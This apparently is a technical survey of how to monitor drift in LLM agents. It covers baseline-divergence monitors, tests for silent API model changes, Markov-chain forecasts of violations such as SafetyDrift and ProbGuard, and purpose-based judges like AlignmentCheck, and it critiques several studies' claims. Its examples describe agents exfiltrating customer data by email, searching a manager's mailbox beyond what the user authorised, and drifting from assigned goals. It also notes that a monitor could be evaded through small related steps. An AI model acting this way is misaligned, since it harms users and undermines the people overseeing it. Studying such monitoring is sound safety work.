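The paper's main mathematical result concerns an agent that somebody keeps correcting. It models drift with a stochastic differential equation, known as the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

The agent drifts away from the reference at a constant rate α, corrections pull it back at a rate of γ times the current drift D, and dW adds random noise of size σ. In the long run, D follows a normal distribution with mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ). The probability that D exceeds its mean by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²).

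For example, if α = 0.05, γ = 0.25 and σ = 0.05, the average drift settles at 0.2, and the probability that drift exceeds 0.4 at a given moment is at most e⁻⁴, or about 2%. The "bound" is therefore an average, which drift can exceed at any time, with a limit on the probability of large excursions. The paper's further observation that the average stays below 1 if γ is greater than α adds little, because the score cannot exceed 1 by definition.

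The mathematics is standard, so the result's reliability depends on how well the equation describes drift. The equation assumes that α, γ and σ stay constant, that corrections grow in proportion to drift, and that the noise is normal and independent from one moment to the next. The sequel adds a technical condition on the starting value. A supplier's update would violate the first assumption, because the assistant's behaviour would jump to a new pattern instead of changing at a steady rate. The theorem also does not help a company whose monitor only reports a state, since without corrections γ is zero and no stable average exists. It defines D as the divergence alone, while the software's score also includes broken constraints.

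Bhardwaj tested the software in two ways. One used a benchmark of 200 synthetic traces, each five to eight steps long, with the violations labelled in advance. The software found all of them. Bhardwaj describes this as a check that the program implements the specification, which is fair because the traces involved no live model.

The second set of tests covered 1,980 sessions with seven models. "Contracted" agents saw the constraints in their instructions, ran under an active monitor and got one chance to revise a reply that broke a soft constraint. "Uncontracted" agents saw only a description of their field of work. GPT-4o-mini judged twelve constraints after each turn. Bhardwaj reports that contracted sessions detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations each that the uncontracted baseline missed. Contracted agents complied with 88% to 100% of hard constraints, and drift stayed below 0.27 over extended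 sessions. Recovery succeeded in 17% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

The main comparison changes the instructions, monitoring and retries together, so it cannot show what the drift score contributes. A separate experiment removes components one at a time, and others cover long sessions and adversarial prompts. None of them is described as testing whether the divergence rises before a violation, which it would have to do to be a leading indicator.

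The sequel tests a different assumption, that agents working together fail independently, and leaves the drift equation untested. In a preregistered evaluation of 18,000 missions, one agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code scored the results. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between their failures, but using one from another vendor made no significant further difference.

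Shared failures make a chain in which every agent has to succeed more reliable than it would be if failures were independent, but they make an arrangement in which one agent backs up another less reliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of three agents that each succeed 61% of the time, where at least two have to succeed. The group fails in 33.8% of cases if failures are independent, and in about 37% under one joint distribution consistent with their measurements. A retailer that has a second copy of its assistant check the first should therefore expect less protection than it would calculate by multiplying the two failure rates.

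### A threshold of 0.877

Thresholds can lose their meaning when they are reused in a different system. *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a platform for coordinating teams of agents. Its drift monitor checks the judges instead of the agents, comparing the distribution of each judge's recent scores with a reference distribution. If the Jensen-Shannon divergence exceeds Θ = 0.877, the platform suspends the judge from voting. The paper attributes this threshold to *Agent Behavioral Contracts*.

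In the original, however, Θ is not a divergence. It is a reliability index that combines compliance, drift, recovery and resilience under stress:

Θ = α₁C + α₂(1 − D) + α₃/(1 + E) + α₄S

The bars over C and D in the original denote averages over a session. E describes recovery from violations in the first paper and counts violations in the sequel, while S compares compliance under stress with ordinary compliance. The sequel gives the default weights as 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. An agent with full compliance, no drift, no violations and no loss under stress scores 1, so a high Θ is good, unlike a high divergence. The first paper reports Θ above 0.90 for all seven models. 0.877 would be plausible as a minimum for Θ, but Qualixar OS uses it as a maximum for a different quantity.

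If the threshold applies to the divergence, it would almost never trigger an alarm. The formula in the Qualixar paper does not specify the base of the logarithm, so the divergence could be in nats or bits. In nats, its maximum is 0.693, which is too low to trigger an alarm. In bits, an alarm is possible but would require an extreme change. If a judge approved 98% of outputs in the reference period and now rejects 98%, the divergence would be 0.859, still below the threshold.

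The stated calibration does not settle the question. Bhardwaj writes that it used about 18,000 agent sessions, but the first contracts paper reports 1,980. The sequel does have 18,000 missions, but it uses them to measure whether agents fail together. The most likely explanation seems to be that the symbol Θ moved from one quantity to another. In any case, an operator should not use 0.877 as a drift threshold without testing what change it would detect.

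The same paper acknowledges a problem with every baseline. If the judges already behaved abnormally during the reference period, later abnormal behaviour will look normal and the monitor will miss it.

### Setting the threshold from the baseline

*Recursive Governance* derives its thresholds from reference data. Its scheme is meant for financial institutions and examines the reasoning an agent writes before acting. An embedding model turns each reasoning text into a vector. The average vector over an approved sample is the baseline, which the paper calls the Golden Path. Drift is one minus the cosine similarity between this baseline and the average of recent vectors.

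The approval process guards against a bad reference period. For the riskiest agents, the baseline needs at least 500 examples that cover the agent's documented tasks, including edge cases, and people must review at least 10% of the examples. The paper acknowledges that this cannot make the written reasoning a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, and it treats a large shift only as grounds for review.

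The three labels roughly correspond to aligned, drifting and violated. An agent is "Within Bounds" as long as its drift does not exceed a threshold δ. Between δ and 1.5δ it gets a "Soft Flag", and a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning while it keeps running. Above 1.5δ, or if a soft flag lasts too long, it gets a "Hard Flag" and goes offline, along with the agents that depend on it. Splitting the response this way makes false alarms less disruptive, since most of them lead only to a review. But a hard flag is still a different kind of label from "violated", because it means a large or lasting change and does not establish that the agent broke any criterion.

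To find δ, the monitor repeatedly draws two samples from the approved data and records how far apart they are. It then sets δ so that only a small share of these harmless differences, such as 5%, exceed it. The value of δ depends on the sample sizes. In operation, the monitor compares a baseline of 500 examples with a window of 100, whereas a simpler calibration splits the 500 into two halves of 250 and compares those.

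The simpler method wrongly put a soft flag on about 90% of sound agents in the highest risk tier. It was calibrated on two halves of 250 but compared samples of 500 and 100 in operation. The variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, which is 0.008 for the halves and 0.012 for the operating samples, so even an unchanged agent shows more drift in operation than in calibration. When the calibration also drew samples of 500 and 100, the drift of the three sound agents in this tier fell to between 70% and 83% of the threshold. Any baseline monitor needs a null test like this to estimate how much an unchanged system varies.

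The simulation's clean split of its 17 agents into Within Bounds and Hard is weaker evidence. The simulation used artificial vectors with 128 dimensions, without running a language model, and added a large shift to the seven agents that the monitor was supposed to flag. Those agents scored 3.3 to 8.3 times their thresholds. This confirms that the calculation works on a known, large change, but it doesn't show how often real agents drift, whether their drift is large enough to detect, or whether it is related to violations.

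### Different baselines for different goals

A single baseline may be too crude for an agent that does several jobs. The retail assistant will send more emails on a day when a courier loses many parcels, even if it handles each case as before. MI9 therefore keeps a separate baseline for each goal and tests whether the agent's behavior has changed for that goal. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence for events such as tool calls. For quantities such as response time, it uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks old and new measurements together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

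An agent could escape this comparison by announcing a new goal, so MI9 accepts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and outside context are consistent with the announcement. It treats drift separately from policy violations, as a risk factor that may lead to closer monitoring or a review of permissions.

Wang and colleagues tested the whole MI9 framework on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and report that it detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. These figures are weak evidence about the drift detector, because MI9 also checks permissions and sequences of actions. Gemini models generated the scenarios and logs and scored the results. The very low "false positive rate" is the share of detections that were wrong, not the share of harmless cases that raised an alarm. Wang and colleagues call for validation in live systems.

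### Change and deterioration

A baseline monitor measures only how far the outputs have moved from the baseline, so it cannot show whether a change is for the worse. If the assistant used to omit the next step in 8% of conversations and now omits it in 2%, the monitor will flag the improvement. The monitor will also report "aligned" for an assistant that has omitted the next step in 8% of conversations since its release, even though that rate has always exceeded the 5% limit.

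This objection became prominent in a 2023 dispute. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks, including some sharp drops. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability. One test asked whether numbers were prime, and in the first version of the study all of them were. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would go from a nearly perfect score to nearly zero, even if it had become no worse at recognising primes. In another test, the newer model put formatting marks around its code, and the study counted the result as code that would not run.

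Both sides had a point that matters for monitoring. The formatting marks can break a program that passes the model's answer directly to a computer, so the change can be harmful even if the model is as capable as before. But the remedy is to strip out the marks rather than replace the model. A measured change needs an explanation, but judging whether it is a fault requires an acceptance criterion.

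*ChatLog* (2023) addressed a different weakness, the use of only a few fixed versions. It recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals. These records can show when a change occurred more precisely than two snapshots can, but the project deliberately did not examine why ChatGPT changed.

A defender of baselines can respond by tracking a feature that can get better or worse, such as a judge's score, and raising an alarm only when it gets worse. This works if the judge is reliable, but the judge needs a standard to score against, so the monitor then relies on a criterion as well as a baseline. Another response is to use "drifting" as a soft flag that only leads someone to read a sample of conversations, in which case the label need not imply that anything has gone wrong.

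### Models that change under the same name

Later research addressed the narrower question of whether the model behind an unchanged name is still the same model. This matters to any company that rents a language model through an API, an interface to a supplier's computers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the question as a test of the hypothesis that the model's parameters have stayed the same. It lists changes a user might face, including further training, a new system prompt and quantization, which stores parameters at lower precision to save money. A test can report a change that did not happen or miss one that did, and every query costs money.

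Such changes are fairly common. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses from which suppliers served one of four Llama models. In the summer of 2024, the outputs of 11 endpoints were distributed differently from those of the reference weights that Meta had released. Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar texts are within each of two samples with how similar they are across the samples. With an average of ten samples per prompt, its median power against a range of alterations was 77.4%, so in the median case it would miss a change nearly a quarter of the time.

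A supplier might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this case by ranking the API's responses against those of a reference model and checking whether the ranks are spread evenly, as they should be if the two models are the same. For a fixed number of queries, this test detected substitutions more reliably than either the maximum mean discrepancy or a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

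Both methods need a trusted copy of the model, which a retailer using a proprietary model does not have. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) instead compares the probabilities that an API's model assigns to possible next words with those it assigned shortly before. Queries ran every hour, and the test compared adjacent windows of 24 samples. It identified 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven providers, 34 of them in models with published weights, where users might expect more stability. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

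These studies are the best evidence for the baseline view. They show that suppliers do change models without telling their users, and that statistical tests can detect the changes from outside. They also confirm the view's limits, because the tests show only that the outputs differ. A supplier may have introduced a cheaper, worse version or fixed a fault, and the retailer would have to check the outputs against its own criteria to find out which.

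### The four situations against a baseline

In situation A, the label depends on which feature the monitor measures. The assistant makes the same lookups and sends the same kinds of messages as before, so a monitor of action types reports "aligned". A monitor that compares embeddings of the replies, or counts exclamation marks, could report "drifting". On this view that label would be correct, because the tone has changed. The company could then look at some replies and decide that it doesn't mind the jokes.

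In situation B, the share of customers without a next step rose from 2% to 4%, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two rates is only about 0.0025 bits. Whether this counts as drifting depends on how much two samples of 200 customers differ when the assistant has not changed. A single disclosure of account data among 200 customers, after none in the baseline, would give about the same divergence. Because the divergence measures how often failures happen and not how serious they are, a company still needs a separate check for its hard criteria.

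A monitor will usually classify Situation C as "aligned", because the assistant has looked up account data and started an email, and both steps are common in ordinary service. One unfinished run also contains too few actions for a stable distribution, a difficulty that Bhardwaj acknowledges for agents with sparse data. A monitor could compare the order of steps with earlier runs, but until the recipient appears, the steps before a disclosure may be identical to those before a legitimate email.

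This view does best in Situation D. If the monitor records recipients, the messages to couriers and household members stand out immediately, because the baseline contains none. MI9 would also flag them, since the assistant is pursuing the same goal in a different way. The company cannot tell from the label whether to welcome the faster resolutions or object to the additional recipients. If it approves the new practice and adds it to the baseline, the monitor will report "aligned" again, even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed.

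## The forecast view: drifting means a violation has become likely

A baseline monitor can show that the assistant has changed, but not whether the change will do harm. The forecast view instead defines an assistant as drifting when the probability that it will break a criterion within some period, such as the next five steps, exceeds a threshold. "Violated" keeps the meaning it has under explicit rules, and "aligned" means a violation is currently unlikely.

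A warning is useful only if it comes while someone can still act on it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, point out that a rule against collisions gives a self-driving car little room to react once the collision is unavoidable. *PrefixGuard* (2026) makes the same argument for agents and trains monitors to warn from the record of a run still in progress, so that an operator can intervene in time.

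Individually harmless steps can also add up to a violation. In an example from *SafetyDrift*, a company asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves what it finds to a file and sends the summary, along with the raw customer data, through an external email service. A monitor that judged each step separately would probably approve all of them. A forecast needs a definition of the violation and enough records of how earlier runs reached it, but not a rule against every such sequence.

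### Absorbing Markov chains

Such forecasts usually use a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between states and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A state is absorbing if the system can never leave it. "Violated" is a natural absorbing state because nobody can take back an email that has disclosed account data.

Suppose the retail company has studied old traces and found these probabilities for a single step:

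| Current state | Next: aligned | Next: drifting | Next: violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Drifting | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let aₙ be the probability of a violation within n steps for an assistant that is now aligned, and dₙ the same probability for one that is now drifting. Both are zero for n = 0. To get the values for one more step, the monitor weights each possible next state by its probability:

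aₙ₊₁ = 0.97aₙ + 0.03dₙ

dₙ₊₁ = 0.20aₙ + 0.70dₙ + 0.10

The first five steps give:

| Steps | From aligned | From drifting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.255 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.282 |

For example, the value 0.170 is the sum of 0.10, the chance that a drifting assistant violates immediately, and 0.70 × 0.100, the chance that it drifts for another step and then violates. A drifting assistant has about a 28% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with about 2% for an aligned one. This gives "drifting" a precise meaning that operators can check against later runs. They can choose the number of steps to match the time they need to respond.

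If the run never ends, the chance of a violation is 100% from either state, because a drifting assistant that returns to aligned can always drift again, and every visit to drifting could lead to a violation. On average, the violation comes after about 110 steps if the assistant starts in aligned and 77 if it starts in drifting.

### SafetyDrift

Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori built *SafetyDrift* on this kind of chain. They describe an agent's position with three variables:

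- Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on five levels from none to credentials such as passwords.
- Tool escalation is the most powerful type of tool it has used, on four levels from reading files to using the network.
- Reversibility is whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

The first two variables can only rise during a run. All the variables together allow 60 combinations, and twelve rules assign each combination to one of five risk levels: SAFE, MILD, ELEVATED, CRITICAL and VIOLATED. Reading sensitive data is MILD. Using a network tool afterwards is CRITICAL, or VIOLATED if the action is irreversible.

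Dhodapkar and Pishori had an agent running on Claude Sonnet carry out 40 tasks in a simulated environment. The tasks came from four categories: data handling, system administration, research and communication, and code debugging. Repeated runs produced 357 traces with an average of 8.3 steps. They used 285 of them to estimate the chain's probabilities and kept the other 72 for testing.

When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all the categories, the chain gave an agent at MILD a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, but an agent at CRITICAL only a 29.5% chance. This happened because MILD occurred mostly in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while CRITICAL occurred in all four categories. The state alone was therefore not enough to forecast violations, so they fitted a separate chain to each category.

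These chains differed sharply by task category. Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a "point of no return" if the chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. In communication tasks the chance was 96.9% from ELEVATED and 85.1% from MILD. In data handling it was between 56% and 67% from every state, and in the two technical categories it stayed below 5%. The name is a little too strong, since these figures are for unsupervised agents and an operator can still stop an agent that has passed such a point.

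The test set had 38 traces with a violation and 34 without:

| Monitor | Violating traces detected | Safe traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Judge that sees one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge that also sees the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| *SafetyDrift* | 94.7% | 11.8% |

*SafetyDrift* raised its alarms an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Its false positive rate was measured on only 34 safe traces, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5% to 27%. The gap between *SafetyDrift* and the judges is still too large to be due to chance.

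Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested variants of their model. A chain that conditions on the two latest states predicted the next state correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the basic chain, so an agent's history matters beyond its current state. But the monitor's detection and false positive rates did not change. Removing tool escalation lowered the accuracy of next-state prediction from 74.0% to 72.4%, while removing data exposure raised it to 80.9%. They kept data exposure because the risk levels would make little sense without it. Nineteen further traces with Claude Haiku showed similar patterns, but that is too few to establish that the probabilities hold for other models.

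### What the task category alone would catch

The comparison favours *SafetyDrift* because its labels and its monitor share most of their rules. Fixed rules based on tool names and file sensitivity classified 85% of the steps, and Claude Haiku classified the rest. The monitor splits classification between rules and model in the same way. It therefore predicts when its own classification will reach VIOLATED, whereas the judges were asked the general question of whether an action was a safety violation.

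The classification also does not account for what a message contains. It records that an agent read sensitive data and then sent an email, but not whether the agent removed the sensitive parts first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. All 100 runs in that category count as violations, but in some of them the agent may have handled the data properly.

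A second problem appears in the paper's own count of violations by category:

| Task category | Traces | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A monitor that ignored what the agent does and flagged every trace in the first two categories would catch 180 of the 186 violations and flag 20 of the 171 safe traces. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the balance of categories and outcomes when they set aside a fifth of the traces for testing, so the test set should contain 20 + 16 = 36 violations and 4 safe traces from those two categories. The category-only monitor would then catch 36 of 38 test violations (94.7%) and flag 4 of 34 safe test traces (11.8%), the same rates reported for *SafetyDrift*.

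*SafetyDrift*'s forecasts make it plausible that it flagged the same traces, though this arithmetic does not prove it. Any threshold between 5% and 56% would flag a data-handling trace in every state and a technical trace in none. The unchanged results with the longer-memory chain are also consistent with this, since extra memory could not help if the category already determined the outcome. It is therefore unclear what the chain adds to the category, apart from the timing of the warning. A category-only monitor has to raise its alarm before the agent has done anything, while *SafetyDrift* typically raises it when the agent reaches MILD.

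Knowing that emails carry more risk than order lookups helps the retail company decide which tasks to supervise, but it does not help an operator choose which of 200 email conversations to interrupt.

### Forecasts within one task

Testing whether a monitor can tell a bad run from a good one requires several runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) collected such runs, mostly from coding benchmarks, in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. They studied failures to complete a task rather than violations of acceptance criteria, but the statistical problem is the same.

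Their measure is the AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one example, an agent attempts each of two tasks ten times, solving the first task in nine runs and the second in one. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a risk score of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk score of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 overall. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten runs get the same risk score.

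The same thing happened on a large scale. Over 99.9% of the comparisons behind the overall score were between runs of different tasks or different models. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 overall, without any data from the run itself. Predictors that used data from the run did much worse within a task. They mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in a run, and did better later and for weaker models. In a simulation with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early was worthwhile only when the score within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues caution that these thresholds depend on the benchmark and the budget.

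*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. It contains 1,000 action sequences in pairs. Both sequences in a pair carry out the same task, but only one serves a hidden unethical aim, so a monitor cannot do well just by recognising the type of task. In one unethical sequence, a university prepares to admit favoured candidates by adjusting its criteria and discussing how well applicants fit particular staff. The monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical act.

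This benchmark reports F1 scores, and a monitor that flags everything gets 0.667. Human annotators averaged 0.907, Gemma3-27B scored 0.839 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. Three specialised safety models scored between 0.175 and 0.261. GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical sequences, and most of the models gave more extreme ratings than people did when estimating how likely a bad outcome was. Operators therefore can't yet treat a judge's statement that a violation is "90% likely" as a probability when setting a threshold.

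The two studies may disagree because they examine different kinds of failure. An agent that pursues a hidden aim has to prepare for it, which leaves traces in the early steps, while an agent that makes a mistake at step nine may have behaved normally until then. In addition, GPT-5-mini wrote the sequences in *PreAct-Bench* with instructions to advance the hidden aim, so the early steps may contain more clues than real ones would. A disclosure by the retail assistant would more likely be a mistake than a plan, so the study with the less hopeful results is the better guide.

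### ProbGuard

ProbGuard (previously called Pro2Guard), by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, used a Markov chain to forecast violations before *SafetyDrift* did. Each state in the chain is a combination of yes/no facts that a domain expert selects. For example, to enforce a rule that a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on, ProbGuard tracks whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time has run out. It counts how often earlier runs moved from one state to another and uses those counts to calculate the probability that the current run will stay safe. It intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold θ. The predictive version of TRAC, by Alamdari and colleagues, is similar but estimates the risk over the next three steps by sampling.

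ProbGuard handles the problem of task categories better than *SafetyDrift*. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned a separate chain for each task or driving scenario, so differences between tasks cannot produce differences in the forecast. However, they learned each chain from only 30 runs. The mathematical guarantee they prove for the learned probabilities would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks, and they present their use of 30 as a test of practical usefulness.

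They tested ProbGuard first on a driving simulator whose software contains no language model. The choice of threshold had a drastic effect:

| Threshold θ | Warning time before the violation | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warnings came at a threshold that also flagged every safe case, so they have no value as warnings. At the threshold without false alarms, ProbGuard still warned before every violation, but in one scenario only a hundredth of a second before. A company needs the false positive rate at the same threshold to judge a claim of "up to 38 seconds" of warning.

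The second test, which used a household agent running on GPT-4o-mini, shows that acting on a forecast can reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard halted every run whose estimated chance of staying safe fell below 0.9, only 2.6% were unsafe, but the agent completed just 10.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard instead added a warning to the agent's prompt, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of its tasks. In this test, the warning achieved most of the reduction in unsafe runs that halting did, with a much smaller drop in completed tasks.

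Wang, Poskitt and colleagues name the Markov assumption as the main threat to their results. If the selected facts leave out something from earlier in the run that affects the risk, the learned probabilities will be biased, and the guarantee does not cover this error. For the retail assistant, the missing fact might be that the customer asked it to copy in a relative twenty messages ago.

Other systems use the middle state for more than a forecast. *DreamGuard* (2026) can pass, hold or block an action. It holds an action because risk has accumulated during the run or because its evidence is too weak. The first reason is a forecast, but the second is closer to the "not yet decided" of the rule-based view, and an operator would respond to them differently.

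### Why every agent "eventually violates"

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every agent will violate safety if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This result follows from how they built their model and is not a discovery about agents. In the model, data exposure and tool escalation can only rise, so an agent never becomes less risky. At each step, an agent has some chance of moving to a higher risk level, and an agent at CRITICAL has a 7% chance of moving to VIOLATED. The model also has no state for a task that has ended safely, so a run can only end in VIOLATED.

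In the data, 151 of the 157 technical runs ended without a violation. Adding a second absorbing state, "finished safely", would let the chain represent these runs, and the probability of an eventual violation would fall below 100%. Dhodapkar and Pishori recognise that agents stop when they finish their tasks, and they recommend using the probability of a violation over the expected length of a task. The retail company should likewise set the horizon to the length of a typical conversation.

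In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) reject a similar claim about their own risk estimate. They argue that the claim that risk will eventually exceed an agent's capacity is unfalsifiable. They instead claim that an agent without adaptive supervision will break some constraint within roughly a hundred operations of its first sign of trouble. They base this partly on another researcher's simulation of 847 workflows, in which performance typically began to fall after 73 interactions. Observation could refute this second claim, which makes it more useful even if the number turns out to be wrong.

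Their risk estimate has three parts:

B̂(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)

U is the risk from a change in the agent's behaviour, and SB is the risk from unequal treatment of different groups. RG, the "reality gap", is the difference between how an action looks alone and what it means in a sequence. For example, one transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same account may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. The system allows an action only if its estimate of the agent's capacity to act correctly exceeds B̂ by a safety margin. It also extends the recent trend of an overall index in a straight line to predict when the agent will leave the acceptable range.

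This estimate combines the baseline view and the forecast view, since U measures change and the extrapolation predicts a breach. But unlike a probability from a Markov chain, B̂ does not give the expected frequency of violations, so an operator cannot compare it directly with the observed frequency. Marín and Chaudhary leave quantitative testing to later work.

### How to confirm a forecast

If the monitor predicts a disclosure and the operator stops the assistant, no disclosure occurs, and nobody can tell whether the alarm was correct. A monitor that raises many false alarms could therefore look successful, because few violations would follow its warnings. The problem gets worse if the company updates the chain with traces from supervised runs. Drifting would seldom lead to a violation in those traces, so the updated chain would underestimate the risk of a violation after drifting.

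One remedy is to run the monitor without intervention for a while and record its alarms. The company can then group the steps by forecast and compare each group with the outcomes. If the chain gives a 28% chance of a violation within five steps, about 28 of every 100 such cases should end in one. ProbGuard's driving test worked this way, since the simulator let the violations happen. For a hard criterion, the company would have to use a simulation with invented customers, where the assistant may behave differently.

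The company could also let the run continue after the first warning and block only the final email. The blocked email's recipient and text show whether the assistant was about to disclose account data, which confirms or refutes the forecast without harming a customer. For soft criteria, where a single failure does little damage, the company can ignore a random half of the alarms and compare the two halves.

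A comparison of runs with and without intervention answers a further question, which is whether acting on the forecast helps. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents on the same tasks in both conditions. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by:

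pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). On a benchmark of household tasks, a pilot with 50 tasks gave r ≈ 12% and d ≈ 56%, so intervention would help only if more than about 82% of runs failed without it. About 89% did, and the best statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 percentage points. On a question-answering benchmark, where most runs succeeded, intervening based on the same predictor lowered one model's success rate from 64% to below 39%, even though the predictor was accurate (AUROC 0.94).

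The formula gives every success and failure equal weight. A retailer would not, because disclosing account data does far more harm than delaying a reply, and it could reasonably accept many disruptions to prevent one disclosure. A pilot like this would still show how many disruptions it is accepting. Because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, some apparent recoveries and disruptions will be due to chance, and the retailer would need to repeat the runs to separate these from the intervention's effect.

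### The four situations as forecasts

In situation A, the assistant has become chatty, but the forecast view calls it "aligned" because no criterion covers tone. The label would change only if old traces showed that chatty assistants go on to break a criterion, for example by forgetting the next step.

Whether situation B counts as drifting depends on the failure rate assumed for next week. The assistant failed to name the next step for four of 200 customers one week and eight of 200 the next, and the criterion allows ten. If the true failure rate is now 4% and stays there, the chance of 11 or more failures in next week's sample is about 18%. If the rate rises another two points to 6%, the chance is about 66%, and if the true rate was 2% all along, it is below 1%. A monitor with a threshold of 50% would report "drifting" only if it assumed the rise to 6%, and two weekly counts are too few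 to show which assumption is right.

In situation C, the assistant has looked up account data and started an email. Checking the finished email before it goes out is simpler and more reliable than forecasting a violation, although the situation seems well suited to a forecast. Forecasts are more valuable where no final check is possible, as with a moving car or an unattended stove. *SafetyDrift* would probably rate situation C as CRITICAL, since the assistant has combined sensitive data with a network tool. But its rules don't include the recipient, so an email to the account holder would also count as a violation. If a chain included the recipient, its forecast would be based on how often such emails went to the wrong person in old traces. If that happened once in 1,000 emails, the forecast would be 0.1% and the label would be "aligned".

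In situation D, the assistant has started writing to couriers and household members, though never with account data. More messages to outsiders mean more chances to disclose something, so the risk may well have risen. A Markov chain cannot estimate any increase, because the old traces contain no such messages and so no record of what follows them. ProbGuard fills gaps by adding one imaginary case to every permitted transition. If the model includes the new state at all, this gives each permitted next state the same probability. With three permitted next states, one of which is a disclosure, the forecast would be a 33% chance of disclosure at the next step alone. The monitor would report "drifting" at most thresholds, but the number would come from the gap-filling rule, not the assistant's behavior.

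## The purpose view: drifting means moving away from what was asked

On the purpose view, the assistant is drifting when its actions no longer serve the customer's instruction. Explicit rules, baselines and forecasts leave out that instruction, so the assistant can be drifting even if it has broken no criterion, behaves as it always has and seems unlikely to break one soon.

The case for this view is that nobody can list every unwanted action in advance. In an example from *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email and supplies the contact record it needs. The agent also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox for material that might improve the draft. A company could forbid searches of managers' mailboxes, but the agent might then search calendars or personnel files instead. A sensible employee would not need such a list,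 because a request to draft an email plainly does not authorise searching someone else's mail.

Monitors based on the other views can easily miss this. If the agent has searched mailboxes since its release, the searches are part of the baseline, and a forecasting monitor can't predict a violation unless someone has defined the searches as one. A purpose monitor needs only the instruction and the trace, so it could flag the searches on the first day.

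Experiments show that agents can lose track of a goal without anyone changing it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They placed agents in a simulated trading environment where two goals required incompatible actions, and measured both what the agents did for the wrong goal and what they failed to do for the assigned one. Telling an agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift in every model. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) summarises results from Menon and colleagues (2026), who found that newer models resisted pressure from competing goals but began to drift when they continued a run that a weaker agent had started.

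### How a judge compares actions with an instruction

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, an early, experimental monitor of this kind released as part of Meta's open-source security software. After each action, a judge receives the user's original goal, the trace so far and the latest action with the agent's reasoning, and decides whether that action pursues an unintended goal. If the user wants a summary of news about renewable energy, a news search passes, but reading the user's private notes does not.

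The judge is instructed to pass any action that is related to the goal, even if it does not directly serve it, and to pass any doubtful case. It uses the trace as context but assesses only the latest action, so an agent could move far from its goal in small steps that each seem related to it.

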